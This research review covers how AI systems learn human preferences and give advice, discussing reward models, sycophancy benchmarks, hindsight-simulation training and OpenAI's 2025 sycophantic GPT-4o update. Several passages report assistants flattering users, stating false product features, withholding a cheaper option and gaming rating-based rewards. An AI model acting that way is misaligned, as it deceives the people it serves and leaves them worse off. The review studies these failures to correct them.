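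People also report following AI advice on more serious matters, such as health, careers and relationships. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of what happens over time when language models personalize their answers, cites Luettgau and colleagues (2025), whose participants reported following such advice after 20-minute conversations with an AI system. It also cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI system's moral advice when it came with a bad justification, so people don't accept all the advice they get. But someone who follows advice to leave a job may be worse off a year later. To learn whether advice helps, researchers have to compare the later well-being of people who received it with that of a similar group who didn't.

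An advisor can also defer to the user. *Tailored to you* cites Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that language models' advice was more sycophantic than people's. A sycophantic advisor tells users what they want to hear, so it might tell Ruth in March that caution was wise and in April that growth was wise. She would feel confident about both choices and never learn that they conflict. An advisor that reported the conflict neutrally would at least let her decide what to do about it.

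### Testing whether assistants leave decisions to users

Developers can test an assistant for some of this behavior before releasing it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI assistants support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to shape their future through their own actions. The benchmark has six parts, each with 500 simulated user requests. One language model wrote the requests, and another scored the assistants' replies, starting at ten points and deducting points for each fault on a list.

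Three of the parts are directly relevant to flagged choices. In one, the user leaves out information the assistant needs, and the assistant should ask for it. In another, the user asks the assistant to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, promises to act on the answer, and gives reasons why the assistant should decide, such as stress. The assistant scores well if it leaves the decision to the user.

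The third, Avoid Value Manipulation, resembles the false alarms of an outcome benchmark. The user has an unusual aim and must choose between satisfying it and getting something most people want. For example, a user might prefer a job that pays $45,054 to one that pays $50,000 because the first number reads the same backward. The assistant loses points if it steers the user toward the money. The test is severe because hardly anyone has such an aim, but the user has stated it plainly, and an advisor has no better evidence of what the user wants.

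Sturgeon and colleagues tested 20 models and found low to moderate support for human agency. Anthropic's models scored highest on average but lowest on the Avoid Value Manipulation test. So an assistant can be good at leaving decisions to people in general and still push those with unusual aims toward ordinary ones. Only the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently asked clarifying questions. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants, but developers can run the same tests on new ones.

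The scores hardly changed when the researchers reworded the scoring instructions or reordered the list of faults, but people can still disagree about what the list should contain. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced user may prefer a quick answer based on a guess to a clarifying question. The users are also simulated, with no later outcomes to measure, so the benchmark can't show whether a real person would have been better off with a firmer reply.

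Developers could extend the benchmark to cover flagged choices. Each simulated user would reveal two conflicting choices, and some would have a good explanation that they give only if asked. The assistant would lose points for picking one of the choices on the user's behalf or for praising both. Some tests should also include a dominated option, and the assistant should lose points if it doesn't point it out. Otherwise, an assistant could earn full marks by leaving every decision to the user without comment, including a decision to pay more for the same electricity.

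## How preference learners treat inconsistent choices

A preference learner usually has only a record of what people chose, so it can't ask Ruth which of her two choices she stands by, as an advisor could. It must turn conflicting choices into one estimate of what people want. The usual methods assume that consistent preferences produced the record and treat whatever doesn't fit as noise, which in effect holds people to a coherence benchmark.

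### Fitting rewards to a cycle

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, is the standard basis for reward models. It gives each option a single number, called a reward, and predicts choices from the difference between two rewards:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If two options have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person chooses either one. If the rewards differ by 0.85, it predicts a 70% chance that the person chooses the option with the higher reward. Developers fit the model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely.

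Suppose Maya compares three chatbot answers, 100 times for each pair. She picks A over B 70 times, B over C 70 times, and C over A 70 times. No set of rewards can reproduce these choices. Setting A's reward 0.85 above B's, and B's 0.85 above C's, would match the first two pairs. But A's reward would then be 1.7 above C's, so the model would predict that she picks A over C 84% of the time, while she actually did so 30% of the time.

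At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A won 70 comparisons with B and 30 with C, for a total of 100 out of 200. B and C also won 100 each, so the fitted rewards are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

The learner would infer roughly the same rewards from someone who flipped a coin for every comparison. Maya's choices don't look like coin flips, because a fair coin splits 100 flips at least as unevenly as 70 to 30 less than once in 10,000 tries. A developer who compared the predictions with the record would notice the pattern, but the next stage of training uses only the rewards, which don't preserve it.

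If the cycle is lopsided, the model contradicts some of Maya's choices outright. Suppose she picks A over B 90 times, B over C 70 times, and C over A 60 times:

| Pair | What Maya usually picks | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, 90% of the time | A, 67% of the time |
| B and C | B, 70% of the time | C, 53% of the time |
| C and A | C, 60% of the time | A, 63% of the time |

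A won 130 comparisons, C won 90 and B won 80, so the fitted rewards rank them in that order. A chatbot trained to maximize reward would give Maya answer A, although she usually prefers C to A. An axiom test would detect this conflict without resolving it. Fitting the model resolves it by counting wins, a reason for choosing A that Maya has not endorsed.

A cycle can also appear in data from people who are all perfectly consistent. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 people, each of whom ranks three options:

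| Ranking, best to worst | People |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

Of the 23 people, 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Three well-known voting rules each put a different option first. If every person compared every pair once, the Bradley-Terry model would put C first, because C wins the most comparisons. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, gives the same result. A developer who pools comparisons from many people has therefore chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realizing it. Before calling such a cycle an inconsistency, the developer needs to know who made each comparison.

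### Models that keep the cycle

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single reward with a position in space. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle at some angle θ. The sine of the angle between two answers takes the place of the difference in rewards:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sin(\theta_B-\theta_A)}}.$$

If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, each answer is 120° from the one it beats, always in the same direction around the circle. The sine of 120° is 0.87, so the model predicts that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time, as in Maya's even cycle. Adding more circles lets the model represent more complicated patterns. On data that Zhang and colleagues built to contain cycles, their model was almost perfectly accurate, while Bradley-Terry did no better than guessing.

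A model that reads two answers side by side can also represent cycles, but it has to process every pair separately. Comparing ten answers this way takes 45 runs, while the circle model needs one run per answer.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, show that the circle model can fail to represent an answer that beats every answer in a cycle. Suppose a fourth answer, D, is better than A, B and C. On a single circle, D beats only the answers in the half of the circle ahead of it, and three evenly spaced answers never fit in one half. Adding circles solves this in some cases, but Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of circles, there are cycles for which the model cannot represent an overall winner. They therefore add an ordinary reward to the circular score. If D's reward is 2 points higher than the others', D beats all three, while A, B and C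 still form a cycle.

This combined model did better than both its predecessors on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, but the reported gain with one small language model was only 1.23%. It did especially well on questions with ties. The results are weak evidence about how often people's preferences form cycles, because a more flexible model can score higher for other reasons.

Without a single ranking, a developer also needs a new definition of the best answer. Huang and colleagues train a chatbot toward a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time. For Maya's even cycle, the chatbot would give each answer a third of the time. For her lopsided cycle, it would give A 29% of the time, B 14% and C 57%, whereas the Bradley-Terry rewards always favor A. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds another training method on the circular scores.

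These models preserve the cycle in Maya's choices, which is an improvement if she had reasons for it. If she was confused and would have corrected the cycle, the models preserve a mistake.

### Noise or bias

When people choose among many options or take a series of actions, researchers often use a broader version of the same idea, called the noisily rational or Boltzmann model. As Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write it, the probability of an action *a* is

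$$P(a) \propto e^{\alpha\,EU(a)},$$

where *EU* is the action's expected utility and α measures how reliably the person picks the best action. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows the person makes fewer and fewer mistakes. With two options and α = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with utilities as rewards.

The model describes slips reasonably well, because people are more likely to pick the wrong option when two options are close in value. But it can't describe someone who usually picks the worse of two options, because it always assigns higher utility to the option a person picks more often. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner could correctly predict each time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

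They instead build particular errors into the model, such as hyperbolic discounting, a form of present bias. In a simple version, a person divides the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *d*. $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110.

The learner models many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise, and calculates how likely each is to act as the observed person did. Suppose Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and eats there instead. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone straight to a closer donut shop. Her route is therefore evidence that she preferred the café until the donuts were near.

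In another example, a simulated person chose the donut shop on two of three trips. A model without discounting inferred that the person preferred donuts, while Evans and colleagues' model gave only a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. That probability rises if the modeler assumes that people make fewer random errors.

Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people two trips that suggested a preference for the café, followed by a walk like Alice's. The explanation the participants rated highest was that the walker had given in to temptation. This is evidence that the model's conclusions match those of ordinary observers, but ordinary observers can be wrong.

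A learner of this kind can find only the errors that its designer has listed, and it may attribute behavior to one of them when the cause is something else. If the list includes discounting and the data omit late fees, the learner will wrongly classify the tenant who was avoiding a late fee as impatient, as the budgeting app did.

### Why more behavior doesn't settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behavior can separate what people want from the mistakes they make. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions. An observer sees only the actions. The worker who picks an apple after lunch and a Mars bar at five fits all of these descriptions:

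| What he wants | How he chooses | What to deliver at five |
|---|---|---|
| An apple after lunch, a Mars bar at five | Perfectly | Mars bar |
| An apple both times | Badly when hungry | Apple |
| A Mars bar both times | Badly after lunch, when he worries too much about health | Mars bar |
| A Mars bar after lunch, an apple at five | Always picks what he wants least | Apple |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit | Either |

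Watching him for another year wouldn't help, because every row predicts the same choices. A learner that picks the wrong row can predict his choices perfectly and still do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits the behavior when paired with a suitable planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data doesn't reveal what the worker wants. Once a program can reproduce his behavior, a few more lines can specify that he wants exactly what he picks, or exactly the opposite. A realistic account of hunger, health and habit would take many more lines. Reversing both the goals and the planner in any explanation also produces another that is about equally simple. This part of the argument assumes a reasonable programming language for measuring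 simplicity, and they concede that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about goals or planning that can't come from observation alone. One example is "People choose better after lunch." Asking the worker doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because his answer is more behavior, and someone who always picked what he wanted least might also say the opposite of what he meant. Using an endorsed correction therefore requires assuming that people usually mean what they say about their own mistakes, which is much easier to defend than an assumption about lunch.

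Learning preferences may be possible despite this result. People infer one another's goals every day, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and gives conditions under which a learner can recover how they weigh one kind of error against another, in some cases even if their decisions aren't optimal.

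The paper also finds that the weights are easier to learn when decisions are more uncertain. If every defendant had either a 1% or a 99% risk of missing court, a judge who detained people above 20% would make the same decisions as one who detained people above 60%. If some defendants had a 40% risk, the first judge would detain them and the second would release them, so the learner could distinguish the two judges. But the learner still needs assumptions about how a judge can go wrong. Without them, it would face the same choice between explanations as with the worker.

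### Predicting what people will choose next

Developers can avoid the question of what people really want by testing whether an AI agent makes the choices those people would have made. Ellis and Huang (2026) used this test in *Should I State or Should I Show?* to compare two ways of telling an agent what to do. They recruited American adults online and analyzed 267 of them after excluding those whose instructions were uninformative or included pasted text.

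Each participant first chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs. Two of the choices were easy, five were hard, and six tested for Allais-type patterns, in which people break the independence rule. Participants then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose between lotteries for them, and they could look back at their choices while writing. Finally, they made 13 new, similar choices without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' predictions. A participant's bonus could depend on an agent's choices, so everyone had a reason to write useful instructions.

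Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's first 13 choices and another copy the same participant's instructions. They also tried other sources of information:

| What the predictions were based on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that the AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
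| The participant's 13 choices | 74% |
| Expected utility with random error, fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

An agent that knew nothing about the participant scored 65%. Written instructions added six points to that and choices added nine, so the gain from choices was one and a half times the gain from instructions. The three-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the hard or Allais-type questions.

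The result for the noisily rational model, in the last row of the table, was statistically indistinguishable from that of the agent with the same choices. A more complex model that allows for Allais-type patterns gave similar results. On average, then, treating departures from expected utility as noise did not visibly worsen predictions of choices like these.

Results differed widely between participants. The agent with choices did better for 46% of them, the agent with instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang counted how often each participant showed an Allais-type pattern or its reverse, from zero to four times. For participants who never did, the two agents did about equally well. With each additional pattern, the match rate fell by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions but only 2.6 points for the agent with choices. These estimates imply that,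 for someone who showed four patterns, the agent with instructions would match about 61% of choices and the agent with choices about 68%. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. When they had to pick one agent, only 56% of those for whom the choice mattered picked the better one, which is not reliably more than half. The main results were similar with GPT-5.4, but the models differed when a participant's choices and instructions pointed to different lotteries. In those cases, an agent given both followed the instructions 67% of the time with Claude and 49% with GPT. A developer's choice of model therefore affects whether a user's instructions or past choices count for more.

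The match rate measures how well an agent imitates a person's choices, including their mistakes, so a match with later choices satisfies neither the coherence benchmark nor the outcome benchmark. In one of the easy questions, one lottery had plainly better chances than the other. If a participant misread the question and chose the worse lottery, an agent that predicted this mistake would get credit for a match, while an agent that chose the better lottery would not. An agent could also score 100% by reproducing every Allais-type pattern.

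This also makes the three-point gap harder to interpret. Suppose a participant writes "always take the higher average payout" and then takes a smaller sure payment. Either she described her preferences badly, or she described them well and didn't follow them. Ellis and Huang favor the first explanation, because the instructions the AI wrote predicted almost as well as the choices did. But the AI based those instructions on the choices, so the instructions would repeat any mistakes participants made when choosing. A better test would be to show participants the lotteries on which the two agents disagreed and ask which agent they wanted to follow.

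### When people change their minds

Training a learner to imitate later choices also requires choosing how much later. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 people included in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time.

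People changed their answers more often when the comparison was difficult, when they weighed more factors, and when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. The link with difficulty only weakly supports this conclusion. They measured difficulty by how close two patients' scores were, and a person whose choices were rational apart from random noise would also make more errors when the scores were close.

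Their evidence about timing is better. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was small (−0.12). They also identified 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable. Bradley-Terry models trained on each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in this group than among the 147 most stable people. In three of four tests, the unstable group's error rate also rose with time since training. Steady random noise could explain the higher error rate, but not its rise over time.

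We can't tell from the choices whether people's values or their attention had changed. The most stable people came to rely more heavily on whichever factor mattered most to them. A learner should favor their later answers if they had worked out what they thought, but their earlier ones if they had become tired and taken a shortcut.

Pooling all of a participant's sessions can produce a policy she never held. If she puts patients with children first one week and patients who have waited longest first the next, a learner that averages the two weeks will give some weight to each. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons, which would help most when an answer has changed. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, so doctors' judgments may be more or less stable.

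### When one person has several priorities

People may also give inconsistent answers because they care about several things that a single comparison can't capture. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person as having several priorities for how an automated rule should behave. They prove that Bradley-Terry and similar models are the special case in which each decision can be judged on its own and the person is never undecided.

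Fairness often violates the condition that each decision can be judged on its own. Suppose a mother wants a rule for sharing two identical toys between her daughter and a neighbor's child, and she gives fairness 90% of the weight and favoring her family 10%. On a scale from 0 to 1, giving each child a toy scores 0.95, because it is completely fair and satisfies the family priority for one of the two toys. Giving both toys to her daughter scores only 0.10.

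Suppose a mother cares about fairness but also gives her family a small priority. A preference learner is used to ask her who should get each of two toys, one toy at a time. Whether it is fair to give her daughter the first toy depends on who gets the second, so she decides by family priority and chooses her daughter. She chooses her daughter for the second toy for the same reason. The learner infers that she wants her daughter to have both. Her answers are consistent, so they would pass an axiom test, and Flanigan and Si prove that no number of further questions of this kind would reveal how much she cares about fairness.

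In less symmetrical cases, priorities like fairness do influence single comparisons, but a standard model misinterprets the effect. These priorities can even produce cycles in a person's choices. The inconsistency is then a sign that the questions were too narrow, and a learner that smooths it away loses that evidence.

A person can also be torn between priorities. Flanigan and Si contrast a choice between saving one's mother and saving 1,000 strangers with a choice between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. Someone might have strong reasons on both sides of the first choice and hardly any on either side of the second. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two sides, so it can predict a 50% chance of picking either option in both cases. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews about kidney allocation from an earlier study and found that 18 of the people showed some sign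 of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard.

They then simulated what happens when a learner forces undecided people to answer. The simulated people resolved their indecision by flipping a coin, following their most important priority, or favoring whoever was most like themselves. The learner's estimates of their priorities were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. On average, the resulting decisions were nearly as good as the best available, with losses of at most 2.6%. But the worst case also matters in decisions about kidneys, and the worst single decision lost 17% to 39% of the most that any decision could lose.

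Letting the simulated people report that they were undecided usually made learning much faster. In one setting with moderate indecision, the learner's error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.16 for a learner that forced an answer. Most of the benefit came within about 25 questions, few enough to ask a real person. Having people also report whether they were torn or indifferent made almost no difference.

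Real people might do worse than the simulated ones, because they could say "I can't decide" to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. A developer could check by giving a random half of users the option and testing which half's fitted model better predicts the choices that users endorse after seeing them side by side. The option is easy to add, and without it the learner cannot distinguish a person who is torn from one who doesn't care.

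## Reward models that score advice by its consequences

Someone who knows exactly what she wants can still give a misleading rating if she doesn't yet know what she is getting. Companies often ask users to rate an AI assistant's advice at the end of the conversation, before anyone has acted on it. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot recommends one whose listing doesn't mention resolution. Buying it is worth 1 to her if it turns out to be 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If she thinks the chance that it is 8K is *q*, she expects a value of

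$$q \times 1 + (1-q)\times(-1) = 2q-1.$$

If the chatbot says it doesn't know the resolution, she might put *q* at 0.5 and expect a value of 0. If it assures her the television is 8K, she might put *q* at 0.95 and expect 0.9. She will rate the second conversation higher, even though the television is the same.

A user who rates a chatbot's advice before seeing its result is rating what she expects to happen, and the chatbot can change her expectations without changing the result. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that people judge unfinished behavior by imagining how it will end. An assistant trained on such ratings learns to raise expectations as well as to give good advice. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimizes for it.

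People can misjudge results even when they can read the whole finished conversation. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated 150 conversations in which AI agents tried to complete tasks for users. Their ratings of satisfaction, clarity and helpfulness gave almost no indication of whether the agent had succeeded. Two language models that rated the same conversations closely matched the human ratings, with correlations of about 0.83 and 0.85, so replacing the people with models would have saved money without making the ratings a better guide to success.

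### Rating the advice after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a training method that delays the rating of an answer until the user has seen a simulated result. It changes one part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, in which developers train an assistant to produce answers that people prefer.

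A simulated customer with a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see all their features. The customer then buys one of the products or nothing. A world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, produces the outcome, such as whether the purchase meets the requirement. The customer waits until then to compare this store's service with a second store's. The developer uses these comparisons for training in the usual way, for example by fitting Bradley-Terry rewards.

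Both kinds of rating estimate the customer's utility *U*, but they average it over different beliefs about the state of the world *s*:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{customer's beliefs}}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{world model's beliefs}}[U(s)].$$

The chatbot's claims can change the customer's beliefs, but they can't change the world model's predictions if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

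Liang and colleagues used a separate rule to score whether customers ended up better off. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A purchase that meets the requirement scores the lowest price that would have met it, divided by the price paid. For example, paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8. This is an outcome benchmark with a single stated goal. The assistants did not train on it directly, so it is a useful check on whether better ratings meant better purchases.

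### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as assistants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and served as the world model. The assistants worked in three settings: an online store, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the assistants on 1,200 further examples.

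Under ordinary training, customers' satisfaction rose while their utility fell. The table shows the final results for Llama-2-7B in the online store, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO trains the assistant against a reward model, while DPO trains it directly on the comparisons. In the hindsight versions, customers learned only about the product they had bought.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
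|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only a failed purchase scores below zero, so a utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. The hindsight score of 0.18 is much better but still low, since a customer who never bought anything would score 0. Even a perfect assistant would average less than 1, because sometimes none of the three products qualified. The pattern was the same in the restaurant and course settings.

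The assistants often misled customers by filling gaps in the product information. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D movies. Two televisions could, one priced at $1,807 and the other at $1,475. A third cost $953, but its listing didn't specify whether it could. The assistant with ordinary training claimed that all three could, and the customer bought the third. The assistant with hindsight training said the third television's listing didn't specify this and recommended the one at $1,475. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which tests assistants in a similar marketplace, also finds that RLHF can make them more likely to state things without regard for the truth.

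Liang and colleagues then ran an experiment with 200 people, half of whom used an assistant with one kind of training and half an assistant with the other. Participants received a requirement, asked the assistant about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

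| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings differ by 0.05 points, far less than chance alone could produce in groups of this size. A company comparing the two assistants by these ratings would have had no reason to prefer either, even though the first assistant's customers would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

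Immediate ratings were still informative when the assistant was honest: among people who used the assistant with hindsight training, higher ratings were associated with higher utility. The researchers found no significant link among people who used the other assistant. A company could therefore find that its ratings predict results well, start training on them, and make them stop predicting results.

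### When the simulator is wrong

A world model will sometimes predict the wrong outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight still helps, because the errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by lying.

This argument works for random errors. Suppose the world model is wrong about a television's resolution 20% of the time. A television that is 8K then gets an average score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and one that isn't gets −0.6. The right television still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.2, so the assistant needs more examples to learn the same thing.

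The argument fails if the errors favor certain products. If the world model treats every television over $1,500 as 8K, an assistant that recommends expensive televisions will get good ratings whether or not they are 8K, and training will push it to recommend them. The assistant didn't cause the error, but its recommendations can still exploit it. Keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt removes the reward for persuading the customer of something false, but not the reward for steering her toward products the world model overrates.

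To test a weaker simulator, Liang and colleagues used the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, as the world model. Under PPO, utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator and −0.71 with immediate ratings. This is good evidence that the method doesn't need an excellent simulator for this task. But the simulator only had to work out whether a product had a certain feature. Predicting whether someone will be glad in five years that she changed careers is much harder, and a model's errors about careers are more likely to be biased, for example toward advice that is common in its training data.

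The simulated customer can also be wrong about people. Liang and colleagues compared it with real people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. The simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample. A customer that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 20 tries. Agreement may also be lower when people's aims are less explicit. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four language models predicted which parts of a personalized research tool's output its users would like, and did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

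A simulator's biases matter more under heavy optimization, because training searches for whatever scores well. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had one language model pick the best of 64 replies to people's personal problems. A second model scored the same replies and measured only 56% as much improvement in quality as the first. The gap grew as the first model chose from more replies.

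Developers can correct a simulator by checking some of its predictions against reality. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to do this when AI systems propose research experiments. One method rescales the predicted scores to fit real results but keeps their order. It would make the television simulator less confident, but the simulator would still rank expensive televisions too high. The other method tests a few of the simulator's highest-rated proposals and gives the simulator the results. This can change the order, and it concentrates the checks where overrated proposals are most likely to be.

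### What the customer still doesn't see

Hindsight training also taught an assistant to withhold information. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. One model had them for $950 and another for $770, but the assistant said only the $950 model did. The customer bought it, for a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. Afterward she learned only that the racks were adjustable, so she had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tried a version in which customers received full information, but real people rarely get full information about the options they turned down.

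Seeing a single outcome can also make good advice look bad. In the earlier insurance example, paying $600 for cover against a $50,000 loss could be sensible even though 99% of buyers never make a claim. Suppose those buyers rate the advice to insure 3 out of 5, and the 1% who claim rate it 5. Suppose also that people advised not to insure rate that advice 5 if nothing happens and 1 if they lose the money. Advice to insure then averages 3.02, and advice not to insure averages 4.96. Simulating thousands of futures wouldn't help, because ratings on a five-point scale don't reflect how much worse it is to lose $50,000 than to waste $600. For rare disasters, a developer should score the expected utility of the advice instead of averaging the ratings people give after seeing single outcomes.

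The experiments also avoided two difficulties in most important decisions, because the researchers fixed each customer's requirement in advance and the result came at once. A person choosing a career may not know what she wants from it until she has tried it, and the job may change what she wants. Her rating after ten years would then reflect different aims from those she had when she asked for advice.

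Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach ratings based on the whole future as the evaluator sees further ahead. If each period's reward can vary by at most *R*, and each period counts γ times as much as the one before, then leaving out everything after period *N* distorts the comparison between two courses of action by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}R}{1-\gamma}.$$

With monthly periods, γ = 0.9 and *R* = 1, the distortion can be up to 9 points if the evaluator sees only the present, 2.5 if she sees a year ahead and 0.2 if she sees three years ahead. This bound covers only what the evaluator doesn't see, so it doesn't show that a simulator can predict the third year correctly.

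### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

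OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update before its release had a similar weakness. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' ratings and finished the release on April 25. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

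This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the update combined several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the thumbs data did on its own. But it shows that a company can't use immediate ratings to catch a problem that such ratings helped cause. The trial users were rating conversations that the flattery had made more pleasant.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reports that by August the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits happen after the advice is given, but they are an ambiguous outcome. Someone may return every day because the advice works, or because she no longer trusts herself to decide without it.

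Users tend to rate an AI assistant's help lower once they notice that it harmed them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied user ratings of Anthropic's assistant, Claude. A language model flagged conversations in which Claude's help could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example when Claude wrote every message a user sent to a romantic partner. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They approved much less often than average when the conversation showed that they had already acted on such help, often with regret. But approval was above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, and most of these users expressed no regret.

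The low ratings after regret are partly a selection effect, because the researchers often identified these conversations by the regret itself. The high ratings for false beliefs matter more for hindsight training, because an evaluator who has lived with the consequences of bad advice can still approve of it if she doesn't realize it misled her.

### Engagement and what people want on reflection

Companies that recommend videos and posts faced this problem before chatbot developers did. They often measure engagement, such as clicks or time spent, and assume that people use more of what they like. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, models users whose choices in the moment conflict with what they actually want. In their model, some changes that raise engagement also raise users' utility, but others make users worse off.

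Suppose a viewer values each minute she is glad to have watched at 1 and each minute she regrets at −1. At first she watches 20 good minutes and 10 regretted ones a day, for a total of 10. The app adds clips that are hard to stop watching, and the regretted minutes rise to 19. Her total falls to 1, but the company sees her viewing time rise from 30 minutes to 39. Two more regretted minutes bring the total to −1, and she deletes the app without any warning in the company's data. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show how engagement can climb steadily in this way until users abruptly quit.

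In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest tweets first. Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked.

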